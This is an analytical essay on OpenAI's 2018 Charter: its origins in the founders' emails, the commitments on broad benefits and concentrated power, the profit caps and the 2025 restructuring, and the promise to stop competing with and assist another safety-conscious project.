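OpenAI published longer extracts from the founders' notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to the notes, on a call in September 2017 Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to a company that would be "essentially philanthropic", while keeping the nonprofit in some form. This account makes it hard to argue that he opposed a for-profit company on principle.

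Musk can point to Brockman's private journal. On November 6, 2017, after the talks had failed, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a company with a public purpose, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI answers that the two men were deciding whether to accept new terms from Musk, including two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time. It says they felt it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit company without his approval. It also says they turned the terms down because they feared being stuck in a structure that could not raise enough money while Musk left to build AGI at Tesla.

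The emails from the time support Altman's account of the central issue, since Musk asked for initial control and reacted badly to a request for a guarantee. They also show that Musk offered a board on which he would eventually be in the minority, though nobody can know whether he would have let the board grow. Brockman was not a neutral witness either, since his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion by the time he testified.

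### The emails of January 31, 2018

OpenAI remained a nonprofit and kept looking for money. Its leaders considered an initial coin offering, which would have raised funds by selling digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team had concerns, and Musk decided not to support it. On January 31, 2018, he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only options were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

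Brockman replied that night that he preferred expanding OpenAI. He wrote that its "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and he listed ways to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. OpenAI should also put more effort into the control problem, give governments unbiased advice, and provide a public good to other researchers.

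On safety, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that communist rule would be preferable to nuclear war. He explained that OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI and was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, he wanted OpenAI to have little enmity toward its rivals and to let people know it.

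Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had recruited to Tesla, wrote to Musk about an hour later. He was pessimistic about OpenAI's chances. He thought that computing power would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. Google, he argued, could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. If OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

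Unlike Scott Alexander, who had worried that openness would help whoever was most careless, Karpathy worried that it would help whoever was already biggest. His argument is a serious problem for the founders' original plan, because OpenAI had promised openness partly as a defense against Google. The argument is consistent with Bostrom's view that sharing algorithms leaves influence with those who own the hardware. But Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be OpenAI's "cash cow", and his employer wanted this too. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and said that Karpathy was exactly right.

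The others refused to join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. Brockman testified that Musk told the staff he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. If Brockman remembered this correctly, Musk thought caution was useless unless the most dangerous competitors were cautious too, whereas Brockman had just argued that OpenAI should be willing to lose.

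### From the draft to the published Charter

On April 2, 2018, Altman emailed Musk a draft of the Charter, said that OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." He was no longer a director, so OpenAI did not need his approval, and his brief reply gives little indication of how closely he had read the draft.

Several ideas in the Charter had already come up in the founders' emails.

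| Earlier emails | The Charter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI must have the best AI results each year (Sutskever, July 2017) | OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" |
| OpenAI's goal is to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (Sutskever and Brockman, September 2017) | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" |
| OpenAI's fiduciary duty should be to humanity (Brockman, January 2018) | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" |
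| OpenAI will not destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race (Brockman, January 2018) | OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first |
| Open research may simply help Google (Karpathy, January 2018) | OpenAI expects to publish less of its research in the future |

The Charter's phrase about fiduciary duty is so close to Brockman's that it probably came from him or from discussions he took part in. The link to Karpathy is the weakest, because the Charter cites safety and security, not competitors, as its reasons for publishing less, and Sutskever had already recommended in 2016 that OpenAI become less open.

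In the emails, Brockman had wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, but the word "nonprofit" does not appear in the Charter. Instead, OpenAI wrote in it that it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". Altman was already working on a way to let large companies invest for a limited return. In March, Zilis had told Musk that the limit under discussion was 50 times the investment.

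The Charter also has no rule about who controls OpenAI, although Sutskever and Brockman had asked in 2017 for a guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Its commitment on concentrated power covers how people use AI, and another covers conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, but neither limits how many votes or shares one person may have. Someone could have taken over the board on the terms Musk had proposed without breaking any explicit rule in the Charter.

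OpenAI changed very little between the draft and the version it published that month. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work, and the published Charter dropped the word "creative". This could make the standard easier to meet for an AI that did most routine jobs but could not design or invent anything, and harder for one that excelled at science and art but could do little else. OpenAI also replaced "assiduously" with "diligently" in its promise to act against conflicts of interest, which barely changed the meaning.

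After a statement of OpenAI's mission, the Charter has four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits** covers using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and the duty to humanity.
- **Long-term safety** covers safety research and the promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, another project.
- **Technical leadership** covers staying at the frontier of AI, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
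- **Cooperative orientation** covers working with other institutions and deciding what research to publish.

Technical leadership and long-term safety are in some tension. A laboratory that insists on being at the frontier adds a strong competitor to the race, which raises the risk in most of the models of racing. OpenAI answers that it must be at the frontier to have any influence over AGI's impact on society. Its promise to stop competing limits the risk only if another project qualifies for its help.

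### Authors and early reception

The Charter is unsigned. OpenAI writes in the introduction that it refined the strategy over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization, but names none of them. The emails show only that Altman circulated the draft and that Brockman had used some of the same language two months earlier.

On April 18, soon after the Charter's release, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified before a House subcommittee on information technology. He included the Charter's full text in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). Clark said traditional controls did not seem to suit AI, which spreads easily as software and runs on ordinary hardware. He therefore argued that researchers, companies and policymakers should develop shared ethical norms, which could later become "templates for law". He offered the Charter as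 an example and said it should become easier and more acceptable for private companies to make such public commitments.

Bostrom had recommended much the same sequence for his common good principle, with voluntary adoption first and law later. Clark did not ask Congress to make OpenAI's own promises enforceable. His testimony also does not show what outsiders thought of the Charter, since he was speaking for the organization that wrote it.

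According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review spent three days at OpenAI's office and found that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the Charter, and that Brockman recited it like scripture. She also found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated in private.

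The Charter seems to have helped with hiring too, as openness had in 2015. The Decoder reported that in a 2025 court brief, former employees who worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 wrote that the mission in the Charter was central to their decision to join. They had a reason to emphasize this, since they were arguing that the nonprofit structure had been a condition of their involvement, but their account fits Brockman's expectation that the moral high ground would help with hiring.

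## The commitment to broad benefits and against concentrated power

The commitment on broadly distributed benefits comes first in the Charter and is three sentences long. OpenAI promises to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expects to need a lot of money, but promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

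### What the words require

The words "any influence" mean that the promise does not depend on OpenAI building AGI itself. If another laboratory built it first and took OpenAI's advice, OpenAI would still have to use that influence for everyone's benefit. But the promise is about deployment, which usually means putting a finished system into use. A laboratory that kept its AGI private and used it to design a stronger one could argue that it had not deployed anything, even though this might be the most important use of the system.

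"The benefit of all" rules out a plan that leaves some people with nothing, but it sets no minimum. Suppose AGI adds $80 trillion a year to the world's income. Equal shares would give each of about 8 billion people $10,000. If the owners gave away $8 billion and kept the rest, everyone would get $1, and all would still have benefited. The heading "Broadly distributed benefits" suggests OpenAI meant more than this. But in 2015 the founders wanted AI to be "broadly and evenly distributed", and the Charter has no word like "evenly".

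The commitment against concentrating power covers today's AI as well as AGI, and the word "enabling" extends it to what customers do. OpenAI could therefore break it by selling a surveillance tool to a dictator long before anyone builds AGI. The word "unduly" allows some concentration, which is reasonable, since a tax office that catches more fraud with AI also gains power. But OpenAI gives no test for how much is too much, and it judges its own conduct.

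Musk had stated the goal more strongly in April 2016. In an answer to a journalist's question, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". A company that owned the only AGI would violate the goal as Musk stated it, but would break the Charter's rule only if someone used the AGI to concentrate power or if holding it counted as a use.

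The Charter calls OpenAI's fiduciary duty to humanity "primary," which puts everyone else ahead of investors. That settles some conflicts, but in many hard decisions the interests of different people conflict. For example, releasing a medical AI a year early might save patients but also help someone build a weapon. A family's trustee can ask the family members what they want, but OpenAI has no way to ask humanity, and the Charter doesn't appoint anyone to speak on humanity's behalf.

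The promise about conflicts of interest was easier to put into practice. When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to own a stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

Bostrom's common good principle covers why a project develops superintelligence as well as how anyone uses it, which makes it stricter than the Charter in that respect. It also requires the project to serve widely shared ethical ideals, which OpenAI's commitment does not mention. The Charter is stricter about concentrated power. A small group that ruled the world well and shared the gains might satisfy Bostrom's principle, but under the Charter OpenAI could help such a group only if it thought that much concentration was justified. Neither text specifies how much each person should receive.

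### The windfall clause

A promise to share is easier to check if it specifies an amount. Under Bostrom's windfall clause, a company would share only its profits above a very high level, and his example was $1 trillion a year. Such a promise costs almost nothing when it is made, because hardly any company expects to earn that much and investors usually ignore such unlikely outcomes.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) develops this into a proposal for AI companies. It defines a windfall as profits that a company could earn only through an AI breakthrough that transforms the economy. The company would donate a significant part of the windfall to benefit humanity broadly, and especially to reduce any harm from the AI that produced it. Suppose a company pledges half of its annual profits above $1 trillion. If it earns $100 billion, it donates nothing. If it earns $1.5 trillion, it donates $250 billion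 and its shareholders keep $1.25 trillion.

Governments could tax the profits instead, but *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories collect monopoly profits. It also lists goals that a national tax might not meet, such as keeping the gap between the nations that lead in AI and the rest from widening. Another reason it gives for sharing the profits is that generative AI is trained on centuries of human work, so the people who did that work, or their descendants, have some claim to the proceeds.

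The clause has two weaknesses. A company that spends all its revenue on computers has no profit to share, so it could become very powerful without reaching the threshold. The clause also leaves every decision about the AI with the company, including whether to keep the promise if the company has grown too powerful for any court to enforce it.

### The cap on investors' returns

In March 2019 OpenAI adopted a related measure, which limited what each investor could receive rather than sharing profits above a fixed level. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap took effect. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. It also limited employees'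 returns.

TechCrunch reported worries that the change would make OpenAI no different from other AI startups. That was a fair concern for any ordinary outcome, since very few investments return enough to reach a cap of 100 times the money. But OpenAI had designed the cap for extraordinary success, in which it wrote that it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

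The cap also filled a gap in Sutskever's 2016 plan, under which OpenAI would share the fruits of AI but nothing would require it to. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described the caps as "binding legal commitments" and said the nonprofit kept everything left over for the benefit of humanity. Unlike the windfall clause, which would share part of the excess, the cap gave the nonprofit all of it, so the public would have depended on the nonprofit to spend the money well.

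OpenAI never fully disclosed the caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would become 619 times after ten years and about 3,800 times after twenty. An investment still below its cap that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it, so the nonprofit would receive no excess from it.

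### Who would govern AGI

OpenAI also tried to withhold AGI itself from its investors. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes a later page on which OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

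If OpenAI had built AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have gone on selling the older models but would have had no right to the new one. The nonprofit could have sold the AGI, shared it with governments or kept it off the market. This arrangement let the nonprofit decide whether to make money from AGI at all, and the cap determined who would get any money that came from it.

The Charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a commercial contract that depended on when a system qualified. Willison cites a report by The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft used a more precise definition in their 2023 agreement. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

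This definition measures earnings rather than ability. An AI might outperform people at most paid work but earn little profit because competition kept its price low. It would be AGI by the Charter's definition, but Microsoft would keep its access. In effect, the nonprofit could not claim AGI for humanity until OpenAI could pay its earliest investors in full.

In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would check any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

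The panel mattered only until April 27, 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The new agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive license and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. These changes spread commercial power among more companies but do not restore the nonprofit's special claim to AGI.

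Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI a "poignant loss". Under the old terms, OpenAI could have decided not to commercialize AGI if that was best for humanity. The statement acknowledges that this right would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public. The nonprofit can still stop a release on safety grounds, but a system that is safe to release can make a few people much more powerful.

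### What the nonprofit received in 2025

The October 2025 restructuring also removed the caps. The nonprofit exchanged its claim to everything above them for ordinary shares amounting to 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, employees and investors other than Microsoft hold 47%, and all shareholders own the same type of stock.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The nonprofit gets these shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" but has not disclosed its size.

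Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let *V* be the total value that the company ever produces for everyone with a financial claim on it, and let *C* be the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. The nonprofit's share is then:

- *V* − *C* under the caps, or nothing if *V* is less than *C*
- 0.26 × *V* under the 2025 terms, ignoring the warrant

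The two are equal when *V* is *C* ÷ 0.74. If the capped claims total $1 trillion, the nonprofit does better under the caps once the total value passes about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
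| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant could narrow the gap in the last two rows. The October 2025 figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. To match the $4 trillion in the table, the nonprofit would need to own 80% of the company, so the warrant would have to give it more than half of all the shares.

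The $1 trillion total for capped claims is an assumption. If the total were just the earliest investors' $100 billion, the crossover would come at $135 billion, below OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. Later investors presumably had their own caps, which would raise the total, as would the reported 20% annual increase. Not For Private Gain argues that a full assessment requires the terms of both the caps and the warrant.

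In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. That is just below the crossover in the example, but the nonprofit could still be worse off with shares. A valuation averages over many possible futures, and the more those futures vary, the more the nonprofit's old claim was worth. Suppose OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth $0.5 trillion or $2 trillion, which averages $1.25 trillion. The caps would give the nonprofit nothing in the first case and $1 trillion in the second, or $500 billion on average, while a 26% stake would give it $325 billion on average.

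### The case for the exchange

OpenAI's main argument is that it could not raise enough money with the caps in place. In a letter to employees published in May 2025, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions (OpenAI, 2025). Investors had already pressured OpenAI to change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that $6.6 billion of funding from late 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not restructured into a company without caps.

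OpenAI needed investors' money. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company would use up another $40 billion in 2027. This doesn't show that every investor would have refused a cap, and some had accepted one for years.

The nonprofit also has something valuable now, whereas its claim under the caps might never have paid anything. Taylor wrote that it had gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit can spend this money on preparing for AGI, while profits from AGI would come too late for that.

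So far the nonprofit has spent little of this wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on a tax filing, reports that at the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had awarded only about $41 million in grants, or 0.025% of those assets. Spending has since risen, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that by early December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Most of its assets are shares in a company that has not yet gone public, so it could not easily have spent them all at once.

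Altman also argued in his letter that the caps made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with "many great AGI companies". This argument is about decisive strategic advantage, since close competitors can keep one another's profits down. If Altman is right, the nonprofit might never have had much to collect above the caps.

In that case, though, the caps would also have cost investors very little. Investors who demand an end to a cap presumably see some chance of exceeding it. They might also have wanted a simpler structure, since ordinary shares are easier to value and sell. But their demand gives the public a reason to think the part above the caps was worth something.

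### What critics think the public lost

Not For Private Gain objects mainly that the public gave up the largest gains from AGI. If OpenAI does moderately well, a 26% stake may easily be worth more than the old claim. If it builds AGI and earns many trillions of dollars, the old claim could be worth several times as much as the stake. The caps were meant for that case, when most people would also most need a share because AI might be doing much of the work they used to do for pay.

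The statement acknowledges that the final terms were much better than the original plan. In January 2025 the nonprofit's stake was reportedly going to be worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. Its previous stake was reportedly about 2%, not counting its claim to the excess.

The nonprofit's 26% stake can also shrink as OpenAI sells new shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. If all of that money bought new shares and the nonprofit bought none, its stake would have fallen to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. The nonprofit would be richer but have a smaller claim on any later success.

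Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed. If OpenAI paused for safety and its share price reached the milestone only in year 16, the warrant would already have expired. The old arrangement gave the nonprofit an even larger stake in enormous success but set no deadline. The new incentive is awkward because the nonprofit is supposed to decide whether a release is safe. Its strength depends on the number of shares, which has not been disclosed.

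### How sharing benefits came to mean access

In 2016 Brockman proposed telling Wired that OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research. In 2019, sharing the benefits also meant handing over profits above the caps. OpenAI's leaders now talk mainly about giving people access to its products.

The mission statements in the nonprofit's annual tax filings changed too, and Gioino compares them.

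| Year covered | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; distribute the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; openly share plans and capabilities |
| 2018–2020 | Much the same, without the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; still unconstrained by financial return, with wide and even distribution |
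| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity"; otherwise much the same |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Most of the attention went to the loss of "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentioned it. The word had been in the statement only since 2022, though earlier versions mentioned safe AI.

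The more important loss for the commitment to broad benefits is the promise that benefits would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Critics could have judged the 2025 exchange by that promise. But OpenAI had already used nearly the same words as the shorter mission in its 2018 Charter, so the change in the filing doesn't prove that its goals changed in 2024.

Altman's letter of May 2025 shows the shift more clearly. He wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought AI should be in the hands of "a few trusted people". That view is hard to reconcile with the founders' public statements in 2015, though it fits Altman's plan for a committee of five. He now wanted AGI to be a tool to "directly empower everyone", and described offering ChatGPT to so many people as one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfill the mission.

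In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman responded with a post on his personal blog. He compared AGI to the "ring of power" in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner great power and corrupts whoever wants it. It "makes people do crazy things", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring". The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes his two ways of doing so: empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control.

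That June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), set the company the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They wrote that access matters because widely shared power makes societies more resilient and free. They also wanted everyone to have an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates, but did not propose any payment from OpenAI's profits. Altman had suggested in his principles that governments might need new economic models for this purpose, whereas the profit caps would have required OpenAI itself to hand over the excess.

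### Whether access spreads power

Access to AI can make people more capable. In his Senate testimony, Altman described Ben Whittle, a pool installer with dyslexia whose client used OpenAI's technology to build him a tool for writing emails. Whittle believed the tool had helped him win a $260,000 contract. Few people in his position could have afforded a full-time assistant. By June 2026, about 900 million people, roughly a ninth of the world's population, were using OpenAI's products every week.

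But power is partly relative. If every pool installer writes better emails, customers benefit, but no installer gains an advantage over the others. Nor do the installers gain power over OpenAI, which sets the price and can limit or withdraw the service. Altman testified that OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models, the numbers that make them work, only to Microsoft, so other customers have no copy to use if OpenAI withdraws the service.

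Access can also be very unequal. A free user who asks a few questions a day and a company that runs a million copies of the same model around the clock both have access to it. Altman wants to put "a lot of compute power" into everyone's hands, which would help reduce this inequality. But in 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had to limit use of its systems because it could not meet demand.

The most powerful AI may not be on sale. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the public always gets a model six months after OpenAI's researchers do, OpenAI has the same advantage as a project with a six-month lead. That advantage is small when AI improves slowly but enormous when it improves fast. Giving everyone a personal AGI could then make people much richer while OpenAI's relative power grew even faster.

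Sharing power would also require giving people some say in decisions. Altman writes in his principles that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle key questions about AI. He and Pachocki also want an international organization that could help the world slow AI development when necessary. But they do not commit OpenAI to handing over any particular decision, and nobody has yet set up such an organization.

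Ownership could give the public some influence, depending on who owns the shares. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing a possible stake for the US government, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Americans might then receive part of the profits through their government, but most of the world's people would not. Depending on the terms, which neither side disclosed, the stake could also increase the power of an already very powerful government.

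Competition is the best reason to think that access spreads power. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can switch to Anthropic or Google, or run an open-weight model, which limits what any one company can demand. If one company pulled far ahead, customers would lose that protection and have access only on that company's terms. Altman has not ruled this out. In October 2026 he told employees about three possible endgames for AI, and in one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He was describing proposals that the industry had discussed, not announcing a plan. If OpenAI did win that completely, its profits would probably go far beyond the old caps.

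## The commitment to stop competing and assist another project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

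This is an odd promise for a company, but it fits the mission as OpenAI stated it in 2018. OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

### What each condition requires

"Value-aligned" is the vaguest condition. Researchers usually call an AI system aligned when it does what people intend, but here the word describes a project, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose values the project must share. The strictest reading would require commitments like those in the Charter, including spreading benefits broadly and avoiding undue concentration of power, while a looser one would accept any developer with decent aims. It is unclear whether a government project could qualify.

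The condition matters partly because assisting another project can conflict with the Charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power. If OpenAI gave its researchers and computers to the leading project, that project would pull further ahead, and a small group might end up with enormous power. Altman wrote in September 2026 that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A project that was very careful about safety but planned to dominate everyone else should therefore not qualify for OpenAI's help.

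"Safety-conscious" describes a project's attitude and habits, and a careful project can still build something dangerous. The Charter doesn't list specific practices to check for, but OpenAI could make the condition more concrete by asking what a rival does. In the same statement, Altman said that OpenAI now prepares "safety cases", or explicit arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI could ask whether a rival does the same, whether it has ever delayed a model, and whether it lets outsiders test its systems.

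The suggested trigger for "close" is fairly early. A project with a 29% chance of success in each of the next two years has about an even chance overall, so a project could meet the condition while still unlikely to succeed in the coming year. An early trigger makes sense because two laboratories would need time to agree on terms and move people, and because help with safety would do little good in the final month. But OpenAI wrote only that this "might be" a typical trigger, so it can choose another.

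"Before we do" can mean two things. The more natural reading is that the other project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI comes close, so the rival must be ahead. It could also mean that the rival comes close before OpenAI has finished building AGI, in which case OpenAI might have to help a rival that was level with it or slightly behind. It would be strange for a leader to give way to a follower, but the second reading suits the purpose of the promise, since a race between near equals leaves the least time for safety.

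The promise is also open to interpretation. To stop competing, OpenAI would at least have to stop trying to build AGI first, though it might continue to sell ChatGPT. Its assistance could range from lending a few safety researchers to a full merger. The effect of that help would depend on how the rival used it. Testing its system on OpenAI's computers would let the rival finish its safety work sooner, but using them to train a larger model would bring AGI earlier and might leave even less time for testing.

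In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI described the commitment as a clause about helping other organizations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". This suggests that OpenAI meant to help the other project with safety rather than speed. The description leaves out the conditions on the other project, but it was a one-sentence summary, and the Charter's wording stayed the same.

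### How giving way could end a race

In Bostrom's example, a team with a working AI needs another six months to finish its controls. Suppose this team leads OpenAI by two months and the next laboratory by nine. If OpenAI keeps racing, the leader has to launch within two months, with four months of safety work still to do, or risk losing. If OpenAI drops out, the leader has nine months and can finish with three to spare. OpenAI's researchers might also help the leader finish sooner.

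The promise could help before anyone invokes it. A careful laboratory in the lead has less reason to rush if it expects OpenAI to stop competing, and a laboratory that wants OpenAI's help has a reason to show that it is careful. Both effects require other laboratories to believe OpenAI and to know what would satisfy it, since they can do little to meet a standard OpenAI has never explained.

The promise also gives rivals a reason to overstate their progress or their caution, since any laboratory would gain if one of its strongest competitors dropped out. OpenAI would have to examine the rival's unreleased models and safety tests before it stopped competing, and the rival might not want to show them to a company that was still free to compete. A neutral third party of the kind Bostrom proposed could inspect them instead.

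If the leading project were careless, it would not qualify for help. This is a serious gap, because careful testing takes time and the first project to come close may be one that skipped it, as Scott Alexander feared in 2015. OpenAI would then remain free to compete and might feel obliged to go faster. Pachocki, whom Willison (2026) quotes on this temptation, wrote that the best argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defenses against other AI. He also wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

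### When yielding is better than racing

Whether OpenAI should yield depends on how much it values a rival's success. Suppose its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth *v*. Suppose also that if OpenAI races, the risk of disaster is 20%, and otherwise it has an even chance of winning. If it yields, the rival finishes first but the risk falls to 10%.

- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), which equals 0.4 + 0.4*v*.
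- Yielding is worth 0.9*v*.

Although yielding halves the risk of disaster, it is better only if OpenAI considers the rival's success more than four-fifths as good as its own (*v* > 0.8). In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, this means OpenAI's enmity toward the rival must be below 0.2.

The decision therefore depends mostly on how OpenAI judges the rival's values. If OpenAI sets *v* at 0.9, yielding is worth 0.81 and racing 0.76. At 0.7, yielding is worth 0.63 and racing 0.68. A small change in its opinion of the rival reverses the decision, and most organizations think better of their own intentions than of a competitor's.

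The required value falls if OpenAI is unlikely to win anyway, because it then has less to give up. With the same risks of disaster, the results are:

| OpenAI's chance of winning if it races safely to the end | Value of rival's success above which yielding is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.86 |

There is a good reason to require that the other project be ahead. A laboratory that has fallen far behind should be willing to help a rival it only half trusts, but one that is level needs to trust its rival much more. However, giving way would relieve the most pressure when the race is close.

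The result also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster has a value of 0, human extinction is no worse than a rival's success that OpenAI considers worthless. If a disaster is as bad as OpenAI's own success is good, yielding is better whenever *v* is above 0.6. If a disaster is four times as bad, OpenAI should yield to any rival whose success has some value. Brockman seemed to hold a view like this last one in January 2018, when he wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

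Sutskever has since become less hopeful about finding a project with ideal values. In his sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 (*ilya sutskever deposition transcript*), he predicted that the person in charge of AGI would be someone very good at handling power, and said it would be very hard for a saint to get there. He thought deciding who should be in charge would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If he is right, OpenAI will probably never find a rival it fully admires. But *v* compares the rival with OpenAI, which would have the same kind of leader, so an imperfect rival could still score close to 1.

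### Who decides, and what counts as AGI

OpenAI does not specify in the Charter who would decide whether a rival qualifies, so the decision would presumably fall to its own leaders and directors. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the board of the business, so they would be deciding whether a company they oversee should stop competing and help a rival.

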